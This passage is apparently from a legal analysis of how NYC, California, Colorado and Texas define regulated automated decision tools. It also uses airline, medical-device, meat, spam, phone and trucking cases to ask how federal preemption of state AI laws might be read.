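*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, their selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, which is known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool produces a ratio of 0.5 complies with that law by publishing the figure, though other discrimination laws still apply.

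The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. In 2023 the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, gave those words a narrow meaning. Under its rules, a tool qualifies only if the employer

- relies solely on the tool's output,
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people or other factors have produced.

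The weight test depends on whether a software score counts for more than any other criterion, whatever its share. If the score counts for 21% of a hiring decision and four other criteria count for 19.75% each, the law applies. If the score counts for 49% and an interview for 51%, the law does not apply, although few people would deny that a 49% score substantially assists the decision.

The department also narrowed the technology covered, requiring that a computer at least partly identify the inputs and their relative importance. Much like "infers how to generate" in the OECD's 2023 wording, this requirement excludes a scorecard with hand-picked weights but includes one fitted to data. The department had proposed an even narrower version and widened it after public comment.

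The statute lists spreadsheets and calculators as examples of tools that neither support decisions nor materially affect people, so it is unclear how the statute treats a spreadsheet that does both.

### Few published audits, and no way to count violations

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and checked 391 employers in the first months after the rules took effect in July 2023. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices from 13, about 3%.

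These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without an audit may use no such software, may never have heard of the law, or may have concluded that its recruiters give something else more weight than the software's output. Two employers can use the same software but have different duties because of internal practices that outsiders cannot see. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. It also notes that publishing an audit may invite a discrimination suit, which could cost far more than the city's fines, which the study calculates at no more than $547,500 a year.

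Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies used applicant tracking software, but such software does not always score applicants, so the gap between the two figures overstates any evasion. Most published results were consistent with the four-fifths rule. However, many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, and the researchers showed that including those applicants could often have pushed a tool below the threshold.

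In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 through June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department that enforces the law. That department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

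Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published an audit. The 17 problems therefore came from employers who had accepted that the law applied to them, and neither review could count the employers who had decided it did not. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance, but its own rule would make such evidence scarce whether or not employers complied.

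The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. That may change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement in general from the department under Commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission.

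### California: from "facilitate" to "replace"

The California Consumer Privacy Act directs the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules that let people opt out of businesses' automated decision-making and learn how it works. The agency's March 2024 draft, *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024), covered software that used personal information to make a decision by itself, replace a human decision-maker or "substantially facilitate" a human decision. Software substantially facilitated a decision if a person used its output as "a key factor". A score that a loan officer treated as a main reason for refusing a loan would have met that test, even if the officer had read the whole file.

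The agency opened formal rulemaking in November 2024. Businesses objected that the definition would cover decades-old office software, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The agency's board approved the final rules on July 24, 2025. They cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means a business uses the output without human involvement. Businesses that use such technology for important decisions must comply by January 1, 2027.

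Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. In *FSOR Appendix B*, the California Privacy Protection Agency responds to commenters who wanted to narrow the rule further, to only fully automated systems, by saying that the statute is not limited to them. Others objected that people tend to defer to software and that employers had already used slight human involvement to get around Local Law 144. The agency replied that a reviewer must spend the necessary time on the analysis and that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage", because doing so would break the law.

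In New York City, too, a wrong judgment about coverage is a violation that outsiders cannot detect. California's agency is better able to check because it can audit businesses and subpoena their records, but it still has to know which business to audit.

The agency was stricter about everyday tools. The 2024 draft exempted calculators, spreadsheets and similar software only if they did not make, replace or substantially facilitate a decision. It gave the example of a company using spreadsheet formulas to choose which employees to dismiss. The final text has no spreadsheet example but still makes the exemption conditional. When a commenter argued that decisions based solely on a calculator should fall outside the rules, the agency refused, saying the exemption would otherwise let businesses circumvent them.

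The final rules thus cover many types of software, but only when the software plays a narrow set of roles. National Law Review lists basic rule-based credit scoring among the technologies the rules can cover when no person really reviews the result.

### Colorado's two attempts

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, applied to AI systems that made a "consequential decision" about a person or were a "substantial factor" in making one. A factor was substantial if it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome. The state replaced the act in May 2026, after an AI developer sued over it and the Justice Department joined the case (Holland & Knight, 2026).

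The replacement, Colorado's SB 26-189, defines automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal data and computes an output that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Its duties apply only if the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, which requires that the output be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The covered decisions concern education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, but not legal services, which the 2024 act included.

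Colorado's law can cover software even when a person reviews its output at the end of the process, whereas human review removes a tool from California's rules. A person in Colorado who has lost a loan or a job opportunity partly because of software can demand human review afterward, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and not simply default to the software's output.

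SB 26-189 has a longer list of exclusions. It exempts calculators, databases and spam filters without the condition that California kept. It exempts spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning or large language models. It also exempts tools that only summarize or organize information for a human reviewer, and general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets them for consequential decisions and their usage policy forbids that use.

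National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) describes the new law as narrower, and its duties clearly are. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* notes that the 2024 act required users of AI systems to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, whereas the new one deals mainly with notice and disclosure. From January 1, 2027, companies must tell people that they use the technology and explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first.

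The definition of the technology, however, became broader in one respect. Specialists disagreed about whether a hand-written rules engine "infers" anything, as the 2024 wording required. Such an engine certainly "uses computation", so one that decides benefit claims now falls under the law unless an exclusion applies. The attorney general may also issue rules on the meaning of "materially influence", and rulemaking can greatly narrow a law, as it did in New York City.

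### Four uses of software under four texts

In the second and third rows below, every applicant gets an interview, and a trained recruiter studies the whole application and is free to disregard the score.

| Use of the software | New York City's rules | California's 2024 draft | California's final rules | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trained ranker rejects applicants and nobody looks at the rejections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
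| The ranker's score counts for 40%, the interview for 60% | No: the interview weighs more | Probably: the score is a key factor | No: a person is involved | Yes: the score affects the outcome |
| The score counts for 40%, the interview and three other criteria for 15% each | Yes: the score weighs most | Yes: the score is the main factor | No: a person is involved | Yes: the score affects the outcome |
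| Managers dismiss whoever a hand-weighted spreadsheet ranks last | No: the law covers only hiring and promotion, and people chose the weights | Yes: close to the draft's own example | Yes: the formula replaces their judgment | Probably: the spreadsheet leaves nothing for people to analyze |

### Profiling opt-outs in general privacy laws

Many general privacy laws also affect automated decisions, usually by giving people a right they must exercise themselves. The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act, in force since July 2024, lets consumers opt out of profiling that furthers a decision with a "legal or similarly significant effect", such as a denial of housing or insurance. Texas defines profiling as "solely automated processing" that evaluates or predicts matters such as a person's finances, health or reliability.

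The word "solely" can be read as describing the processing or the decision. If a landlord's software computes a score and a manager then weighs it against references, only the processing was solely automated. The definition attaches the word to the processing, so a tenant can argue from the text for the right to opt out. The landlord can answer that "solely" would mean little unless it excluded cases where a person decides. Virginia's privacy law has a similar opt-out, but its definition refers to "automated processing" without "solely", which makes the landlord's argument harder.

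Other parts of the Texas act exclude many of the decisions that decision-tool laws were written to cover. People acting in an employment context are not "consumers" under the act, so a job applicant cannot use the opt-out against a résumé ranker. The act also exempts financial institutions subject to federal financial privacy law, which excludes most lenders. The remaining protection is limited, does not refer to AI, and is part of a general personal data statute.

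### Why a state's own wording may not protect its law

A court would apply the federal definition of artificial intelligence to the software that a state regulates, whatever the state calls it. Avoiding the term "artificial intelligence" or defining it narrowly would therefore not necessarily protect a state law from a federal preemption provision.

California's privacy agency deleted the definition of artificial intelligence from its draft rules to simplify them. One commenter worried that companies would then claim their software was AI and therefore exempt. The agency answered that the rules apply to any technology that meets the definition of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), "including when the ADMT leverages AI". The answer is sensible under California law, but a company arguing for preemption could quote it as proof that the rules regulate AI.

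Narrowing a state law may not protect it from preemption. If the operative verb fits and no saving clause applies, the state can no longer enforce its law against programs that the federal definition also covers. When a state narrows its law, it may remove exactly the programs that the federal definition doesn't cover. New York City's rules cover only tools whose weights a computer helped to choose. A federal definition that requires inference would probably include all of them, so the city could lose the entire law if the federal provision also reaches local laws. Colorado's wider definition includes hand-written rules engines, which the same federal definition might miss, so part of Colorado's law could survive. If the federal provision also names automated decision systems, as the House's moratorium did, that part is at risk too.

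The federal wording can also leave state laws outside preemption. Out of Control's article *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* argues that most state laws on decision tools fall outside the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act. States usually call anyone who builds decision software a "developer", while the bill uses the word for those who train the underlying model. Lawyers dispute how this applies to Colorado's SB 26-189, but both sides must argue from the federal definitions.

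A law's wording matters more when a federal provision exempts generally applicable laws. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, finds that little is certain about the phrase except that laws singling out AI do not qualify. A legislature that names AI in a new duty therefore loses its best argument for the exemption. Illinois named AI when it added an AI subsection to its Human Rights Act, and New York City did so when it listed artificial intelligence among the techniques its law covers.

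Tennessee took the opposite approach in its ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects musicians against unauthorized use of their voices. It bans copying an artist's voice by any technological means without mentioning AI, although, as Bullock observes, legislators obviously passed it because AI had made convincing copies possible. A judge who looked only at the text would probably call the ban generally applicable, since it covers a spliced tape as well as a cloned voice. A judge who looked at the legislature's purpose, or at whom the ban mostly affects, might disagree. The act also makes people liable for knowingly supplying an "algorithm, software, tool" whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. That clause doesn't mention AI either, but it targets a kind of product and is harder to defend as a general rule of conduct.

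Bullock adds the harder case of an old law that was not written with AI in mind but burdens AI more than other technologies. He expects courts to disagree about such laws for years. This uncertainty causes problems even if states eventually win, because a company can raise the argument in every case until an appeals court settles it.

Laws on decision tools are also open to the objection that they single out AI, or software generally. Colorado's act sounds neutral because it applies to anything that "uses computation", but its spreadsheet exemption excludes spreadsheets that use machine learning or large language models. A company could argue that the act therefore treats AI worse than other software with the same function. Even a neutral decision-tool law singles out software, since it puts no matching duty on a manager who decides unaided. That would matter a great deal if the federal provision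 covered automated decision systems as well as AI, but not if it covered only AI. Out of Control favors reading the 2026 bill's preemption narrowly, but accepts that courts will be unsympathetic to clever wording designed to get around it.

A state could go further and write rules about decisions, without mentioning tools. New York City, for example, could require every employer to publish selection rates by sex and race, whether software or people did the screening. Federal guidelines already apply the four-fifths rule to all hiring methods in this way. Such a law would have a strong claim to be generally applicable, and employers could no longer avoid it by changing how much weight they give a score. But it would also require new reports from thousands of employers who use no screening software, and applicants would no longer be told that a program had ranked them.

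## How courts have read "regulating" and "generally applicable" in older preemption laws

A duty that binds every employer, whether people or software do the screening, looks like a generally applicable law. It is hard to predict whether a judge would agree, because no court has interpreted an enacted federal statute that preempts state AI laws. The best evidence comes from older cases about airlines, medical devices, slaughterhouses, trucks and email, in which judges decided how broadly to read similar words. Congress copied the main phrase of its 1994 trucking statute from the 1978 airline statute, and courts use decisions about one to interpret the other.

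### "Relating to": airline fares and general consumer law

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enforcing any law "relating to rates, routes, or services" of an airline. In 1987 the National Association of Attorneys General adopted guidelines on airfare advertising. Airlines had to print the restrictions on a cheap fare in type of a minimum size, include taxes and surcharges in the advertised price, and avoid the word "sale" unless the fare was temporary and well below the usual one. The association said the guidelines created no new law but explained how the states' existing statutes on deceptive trade practices applied to airlines. The attorneys general of seven states, including Massachusetts, then warned the major airlines that leaving out surcharges was illegal, and Texas threatened to sue.

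The airlines sued first and largely won, by five votes to three, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morales v. Trans World Airlines, Inc.* (1992). Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion gave "relating to" its dictionary meaning of having a bearing on or connection with something. The Act therefore preempted any state enforcement action that had a connection with, or made reference to, rates, routes or services. The guidelines referred to fares throughout, and Scalia thought they would also change fares. An airline's costs for a flight are almost fixed, so it sells some seats at high prices to business travelers and the rest at low prices with restrictions. Requiring long disclosures in every small advertisement would make the cheap seats harder to sell.

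Texas argued that the Act preempted only laws addressed to airlines, not general laws. Scalia wrote that this reading would create "an utterly irrational loophole", because a state could undo deregulation by applying a general statute to a particular airline. Texas also relied on an older saving clause for existing legal remedies. Scalia answered that the clause was left over from the period before preemption, and that a general saving clause could not override a specific preemption provision. The provision applied even where state and federal law agreed, because Congress had not limited it to inconsistent state laws.

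The majority accepted that some state actions affect fares in "too tenuous, remote, or peripheral a manner" for preemption. It denied that its reasoning would preempt state gambling laws on airplanes, but declined to say where it would draw the line. Five years later, in a case about employee benefits, Scalia himself wrote that applying "relate to" literally was "a project doomed to failure", since everything is related to everything else.

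In Massachusetts's 2024 advisory on AI, as in the airline guidelines, an attorney general explained how a general consumer statute applied to one industry. If Congress preempted state laws "relating to" AI, a lender in Earnest's position could cite *Morales* against the terms that govern its underwriting models. Chapter 93A as a whole would not be preempted, because in *Morales* the Supreme Court threw out the part of the injunction that went beyond the fare rules Texas had threatened to enforce.

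The reach of a preemption clause depends on the object of a phrase such as "relating to" as much as on the phrase itself. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, points out that the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 left most state aviation law untouched, including airport zoning, pilot licensing and liability for damaged luggage. The Act preempted state laws "relating to rates, routes, or services", whereas the House's 2025 moratorium named a whole technology. If the Act had instead covered laws "relating to airplanes", it would have displaced far more state law.

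### "Requirements": a burst catheter and a ban on selling pork

Some preemption clauses use the noun "requirement" to describe state law, while others use a verb. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from maintaining any safety or effectiveness requirement "with respect to a device" that is "different from, or in addition to" federal requirements.

In 1996 a doctor inflated a balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's artery to ten atmospheres of pressure, above the limit of eight on its label. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued the manufacturer under New York's common law, the judge-made rules on negligence and defective products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed and approved the catheter before it went on sale.

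In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the Riegels' New York common-law claims over a Medtronic catheter. Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that a verdict against a manufacturer establishes that it broke a legal duty, so common-law duties are "requirements" just as statutes are. He thought juries deserved less deference than regulators because a jury sees the patient a design injured but not the patients it helped. The Riegels argued that New York's negligence rules cover every kind of product and are therefore not requirements "with respect to" devices. Scalia found nothing in the text that limited preemption to rules about devices alone, so it was enough that New York was applying its general duty to this catheter.

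Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, writing that when a preemption clause has more than one plausible reading, courts ordinarily choose the one that preserves state law. She also found it hard to believe that Congress had, without comment, taken away injured patients' only means of compensation.

"Requirement" covers more than some alternative terms. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that "a law or regulation" in a boating safety statute did not cover common-law claims, partly because another clause preserved them. The choice of term could therefore decide whether someone harmed by an AI product may still sue for negligence.

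Unlike the airline clause, the device clause lets states provide damages for conduct that already violates federal rules, because it preempts only requirements that differ from federal ones. A clause worded this way would help Massachusetts with the claims against Earnest that rest on federal lending law, but one worded like the airline clause would not.

The FDA had also issued a regulation that exempted state requirements "of general applicability" from preemption. The exemption covered rules whose purpose relates to other products as well as devices, such as electrical codes, and unfair trade practice rules that are not limited to devices. The Riegels argued that negligence law fits this description. The FDA disagreed, saying the exemption protected laws that affect devices only incidentally, while general duties of care "directly regulate" a device's design.

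Scalia found the FDA's distinction unconvincing, since an electrical code also controls how a manufacturer may design a device. He did not adopt the Riegels' reading either, and concluded that the regulation "can add nothing to our analysis but confusion". The regulation's wording is closer to the exceptions in recent AI bills than anything else in these cases, but the Supreme Court declined to settle what it meant.

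Four years later the Court had to decide whether a state can avoid preemption by regulating a related activity. The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from adding requirements about a slaughterhouse's "premises, facilities and operations". Federal rules let a slaughterhouse keep a pig that cannot walk and sell its meat if an inspector approves the carcass. In 2008 an undercover video showed workers at a California slaughterhouse dragging, kicking and shocking sick cows. California responded by barring slaughterhouses from accepting animals that cannot walk and from selling their meat, and by requiring them to kill any such animal immediately and humanely. The maximum penalty was a year in jail and a $20,000 fine.

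The meatpackers' trade association challenged the law as it applied to pigs and won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). The ban on sales was the hardest part of the case because the federal clause does not usually prevent states from regulating what slaughterhouses sell. The Humane Society, which defended the law, argued that the ban applied only after a slaughterhouse had finished its operations and at most gave the slaughterhouse an incentive to handle pigs differently. Justice Elena Kagan answered that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", because its purpose and inevitable effect were to make them remove these pigs from production. If such bans were allowed, she wrote, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in any other way, which would "make a mockery" of the federal clause.

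Under this functional test, a judge considers what a state law makes people do as well as the activity it names. Kagan also described a limit by distinguishing state bans on butchering horses for human food. Appeals courts had upheld those bans, but she did not endorse their decisions. A horse ban keeps horses out of the slaughterhouse, so it doesn't control what happens inside. California's law could not keep out every pig it covered, because many become unable to walk in transit or after delivery, and the law controlled how the slaughterhouse handled them.

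A similar problem arises if a federal provision protects the development of AI models and a state regulates only their release. Suppose the state bans the release of any chatbot whose developer did not filter certain material out of its training data. The ban applies to release, but a company can comply only by changing how it trains the model. In 2026, Bullock used *Harris* to make this kind of argument about the Great American AI Act. However, the meat statute preempts "requirements" and does not contain the verb "regulate", so a court would have to decide whether the functional test applies to different wording.

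### What courts have said about "regulate"

The House moratorium used the bare verb "regulating". States' most useful authority on this word is a remark in *Morales*. Texas had argued that the airline provision barred states only from setting fares and routes themselves. Scalia replied that if Congress had meant that, it would have forbidden states to "regulate rates, routes, and services". He quoted an earlier decision, *Pilot Life*, for the common-sense view that a law regulates a matter only if it is "specifically directed toward" it. On that view, neither Chapter 93A nor a speed limit regulates AI. Frazier and Thierer reached a similar result through the presumption against preemption.

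The remark has two weaknesses as a precedent. First, the Supreme Court did not need it to decide the case, since the airline provision does not contain the word. Second, *Pilot Life* concerned a saving clause, which preserved state laws that "regulate insurance" from the federal law on employee benefits. Reading "regulate" narrowly there shrank the exception and so extended preemption. Reading it narrowly in an AI preemption provision would instead limit preemption, although the word's ordinary meaning should not depend on which side it helps.

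Companies could find support in two statements that use "regulate" to describe a law's practical effect, though neither interpreted the word in a preemption clause. In *Harris*, Kagan wrote that the sales ban "regulates how slaughterhouses must deal with" the pigs, even though the ban mentioned only sales. In *Riegel*, the FDA said that negligence law, which names no product, directly regulates a device.

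### "Expressly regulates": the federal spam law

Congress chose narrower words for commercial email. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 displaces a state law that "expressly regulates the use of electronic mail to send commercial messages", except for rules against falsity or deception in those messages. It also preserves state laws "not specific to electronic mail", such as trespass, contract and tort law. The Act therefore displaces a state law only if that law singles out email.

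The first federal appeals court to interpret the clause did so in a dispute over a dating website, LonghornSingles.com. Out-Law News' *University spam blocking constitutional, says court* reports that the company behind the site obtained students' addresses from the University of Texas through a public records request. After receiving complaints, the university sent the company a letter demanding that it stop emailing students, then blocked 59,000 of its messages, although the messages complied with the federal law. The company argued that the federal law preempted the university's policy.

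The preemption claim failed in the Fifth Circuit's *White Buffalo Ventures, LLC v. University of Texas at Austin* (2005). According to Gelman's *Public Universities can regulate speech when they act as ISPs* (2005), the court relied on a separate exemption that lets internet access providers set stricter rules on spam. The university qualified, despite being part of the state, because it provided internet access to its students. Ackerman, in *White Buffalo*, doubts that the court needed to interpret the preemption clause at all.

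The decision does little to define the outer limit of "expressly regulates", but it is relevant to Maryland's AI Governance Act. A public body can be both a government and an ordinary market participant, and Gelman sees no reason to treat a public university that provides internet access differently from a private one. Maryland could similarly describe its purchasing rules as conditions it sets as a customer. However, the university could point to an exemption Congress had written for access providers, and Maryland's case would be much weaker if the federal provision contained no exemption for procurement.

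The exception for falsity or deception also has limits. The blog post *Fourth Circuit* (2006) quotes the federal clause beside an Oklahoma statute that prohibited email misrepresenting its point of origin or transmission path. An Oklahoma company sued under that statute over cruise advertisements with inaccurate routing information. In *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics* (2006), the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals held that federal law preempted the claims because the exception protects state rules against real deceit but does not let a state punish immaterial errors. Even when a saving clause names a subject such as deception, a court must still decide whether a particular state duty falls within that subject.

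### Ranking the operative verbs

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers "specifically regulating", a phrase no existing federal preemption law contains, narrower than "relating to" but broader than "expressly regulates". He thinks "expressly regulates" sets a facial test, under which a judge asks only whether the state law's text names the subject and regulates it.

The table adds "requirement" and "regulating" on its own to his comparison, and lists the phrases from widest to narrowest. All five can reach a state law that names AI and puts duties on it. They differ on the two kinds of law in the right-hand columns.

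| Operative words | Main evidence | A general ban on deception, enforced against an AI product | A law that affects only AI products without naming them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "relating to" | *Morales* | Reached, unless the connection is remote | Reached |
| "requirement with respect to" | *Riegel* and *Harris* | Reached if it differs from a federal requirement | Reached on the same condition |
| "regulating" | The remark in *Morales* | Probably not reached, though a company could argue from the law's effect | Probably reached |
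| "specifically regulating" | No decision; Bullock's comparison | Very probably not reached | Open to argument: yes on a functional test, no on a facial one |
| "expressly regulates" | The text of CAN-SPAM | Not reached | Probably not reached |

The order is least certain in the middle. If "regulating" already means "specifically directed toward", then adding "specifically" changes little. States would answer that courts try to give every word in a statute some effect, so the adverb must narrow the verb further. "Requirement" is also hard to place, because clauses that use it usually measure state law against federal standards. If a bill set no federal AI standards, a court would have nothing to compare the state requirement with.

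Added words can narrow a broad preemption phrase. When Congress reused the airline wording for trucking companies in 1994, it added "with respect to the transportation of property". In a later case about a towing company, the Supreme Court said this addition "massively limits" the preemption. An AI bill could similarly limit preemption to laws about, for example, the training of models.

### A definition that would have covered ordinary phones

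Courts can also limit a statute through its definitions. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls and texts from an "automatic telephone dialing system", defined as equipment that can store or produce telephone numbers, "using a random or sequential number generator", and dial them. Facebook sent Noah Duguid texts warning that someone had logged in to his account, although he didn't have one. He asked Facebook to stop and eventually sued. Facebook's system texted stored numbers and, he argued, did not need to generate them. He read the words about a number generator as applying only to "produce", so any equipment that stored numbers and dialed them automatically would qualify.

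The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Duguid in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion relied mainly on the grammatical rule that a phrase set off by a comma after two parallel verbs normally modifies both. She added that Duguid's reading would classify virtually every modern cell phone as an automatic dialing system, since phones can store and dial numbers, and would expose people to liability for ordinary uses such as automated text replies. Duguid warned that the narrow reading would make the law useless against newer technology. Sotomayor answered that the Court could not update a statute Congress had written for older equipment.

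*Duguid* was not a preemption case, but a broad definition of AI raises the same problem. A state could cite it if a company claimed that a federal definition covers a spreadsheet. The case would be most useful where the text can be read two ways, as the 2020 federal definition can. A judge who found the wide reading implausible could treat that definition's sentence on models as a condition and exclude the spreadsheet.

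The argument is weaker if the text has no such ambiguity. The House moratorium named statistical modeling and data analytics, and a court can't easily ignore items that Congress listed. The consequences also differ. Duguid's reading would have made ordinary phone users liable, which is easy to see as a mistake. A wide definition in a preemption provision frees companies from state duties, and a judge might think Congress wanted that, unless the presumption against preemption persuades the judge otherwise.

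### A California labor law and the trucking industry

Courts most often discuss general laws in trucking cases. A 1994 federal statute preempts state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of a trucking company. California's Assembly Bill 5, enacted in 2019, presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things. One is that the worker does work outside the company's usual business, which is hard for a trucking company to show about a driver.

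The California Trucking Association, whose members hire independent drivers with their own trucks, sued the state. It alleged that its members would have to buy trucks, provide meal breaks and drop routes, and that their costs could rise by 150% or more. A district judge blocked enforcement against trucking companies. In *California Trucking Association v. Bonta* (2021), two of three Ninth Circuit judges reversed his order.

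Judge Sandra Ikuta's majority opinion described a generally applicable law as one that affects people "solely in their capacity as members of the general public" and applies to "hundreds of different industries". The labor law qualified because it treated trucking companies as employers like any others. It exempted certain occupations, but Ikuta observed that labor laws typically do.

In addition to general applicability, Ikuta considered where in a company's business the law acts and what result it compels there. The labor law acts on the relationship between a company and its workers, and higher costs were not enough to relate it to prices, routes or services. She contrasted it with negligence claims against freight brokers. Negligence law is just as general, but the same court had found that such claims relate to a broker's services because they act at the point where the broker serves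 a customer. A separate exception for safety rules had saved the claim in that case.

Judge Mark Bennett dissented, arguing that a law that changes how companies treat their workers can also significantly affect what they offer customers. He would have asked directly how large that effect was. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit had taken a view closer to his in a 2016 case about an identical part of a Massachusetts law. It found that forcing a delivery company to use employees could affect its services and routes enough to fall under the federal provision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the California case in 2022, leaving the disagreement in place.

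The duties in the Earnest settlement would fall into two groups under Ikuta's question about where a law acts. A rule that rejection letters must state the true reason acts on the relationship between a lender and its customers, while a rule that the lender must keep an inventory of training data acts on how it builds and maintains its models. If a federal provision protected only the development of models, the rule on letters would be much less likely to be preempted, although both rules come from the same general statute.

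### Two tests for "generally applicable"

Ikuta's description combines two tests that usually give the same answer. One is whether a state law's text singles out an industry or technology, and the other is whether the law's burden falls mainly on it. California's labor law is generally applicable under both tests because it does not single out trucking and affects many other industries. Under an AI provision, the two tests would sometimes give different answers.

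CAN-SPAM's clause preserving state laws "not specific to electronic mail" comes closest to the text test. A judge can apply this test by reading the state law, and a company can usually predict the result before anyone sues. Chapter 93A and the general ban in the Illinois Human Rights Act pass, while the Illinois AI subsection and Maryland's procurement rules fail.

The text test is weak because legislators can avoid a word, as Tennessee's did in the ELVIS Act. Kagan's objection to the sales ban in *Harris* would apply to a state that went further and described machine learning in other words. A sensible version of the test would therefore cover definitions that only AI can meet as well as the name.

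The burden test is harder to avoid, but it requires evidence about the market, and its result can change over time. Suppose a state has long required every lender to tell applicants the main reason they were rejected. When loan officers made most decisions, most of the burden fell on people. Once nearly all lenders use software to score applicants, complying mostly means making the software produce reasons. Under a strict burden test, the law would then stop being generally applicable because the industry adopted AI, even though the state had not changed it. The same would happen to more old laws as AI use spread.

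A court could moderate this by asking whether AI bears a heavier burden than other ways of doing the same task. A lender has to give a reason for its decision whether it uses a loan officer or a scoring program, so the lending rule would remain general even if every lender used software. The House's "comparable functions" exception resembles this approach, and both are hard to apply to products that lack an older equivalent.

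Legislators' motives may also be evidence. Land Line's *Ninth Circuit rules AB5 not preempted, lifts injunction* reports that truckers cited remarks by the sponsor of California's labor law to argue that the state had designed it to target trucking. The Ninth Circuit still treated it as a general law, which favors Tennessee's act. But the labor law affected hundreds of other industries, whereas a ban on copying voices mainly affects businesses that sell or use voice software.

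A judge also has to decide which text to examine. Texas enforced a general statute in *Morales*, but the Supreme Court examined the guidelines, which named airfares in every provision. If a court examined the Earnest settlement that way, the terms on underwriting models would count against Massachusetts. The state would have a stronger case under an exception for "generally applicable laws" than under one that protected only enforcement that treats AI like everything else.

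### How far the older cases answer the AI question

Bullock concludes that the case law gives little guidance on what "generally applicable" would mean in an AI preemption statute. The decisions mostly support him, because none of them interprets those words in an exemption enacted by Congress. In *Morales*, the Supreme Court rejected the states' argument from general applicability when interpreting a very broad preemption phrase. In *Bonta*, general applicability was one factor in deciding whether a law was "related to" trucking services. Only *Riegel* involved a written exception for general requirements, and that exception was in an agency regulation, which the Court set aside as confusing.

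The cases are more helpful on Bullock's example of an old law that happens to burden AI more than other technologies. In *Bonta*, the trucking association alleged very high costs, and its members' business model depended on the practice the state was restricting. The majority still called the law general, although it accepted that a general law might in theory affect employment so strongly that it effectively fixed prices or routes. This suggests that a law many industries must obey can still be generally applicable even if it burdens one of them heavily. The decision does not settle whether a law that burdens almost no one except AI companies would qualify, and the First Circuit's contrary result shows that other courts may weigh burdens differently.

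The decisions offer conflicting guidance on laws that respond to AI without naming it. *Bonta* suggests that evidence of a legislature's aims matters little if the law applies widely, while *Harris* treated the purpose and inevitable effect of California's sales ban as reasons for preempting it. The difference may come from the statutes, since the sales ban was part of a law that was written for slaughterhouses and similar businesses and was not general. Tennessee's act falls somewhere between the two.

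Congress could remove much of this uncertainty by listing examples of laws that are not preempted, as CAN-SPAM does with trespass, contract and tort law. If an AI bill listed consumer protection and civil rights statutes, no one could plausibly argue that it preempts Chapter 93A itself or the general ban in the Illinois Human Rights Act. A company could still argue that a particular settlement is preempted, as the airlines did with the fare guidelines, unless the list also covered the enforcement of those statutes against AI systems.

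## The ten-year moratorium passed by the House in May 2025

The House moratorium on state AI laws, section 43201(c) of H.R. 1, used general phrases to describe both the laws that states could no longer enforce and the exceptions, and it named no protected statutes. Whether states could still enforce their consumer protection, civil rights and procurement laws would therefore have depended on how courts read those phrases, and lawyers disagreed about them within days.

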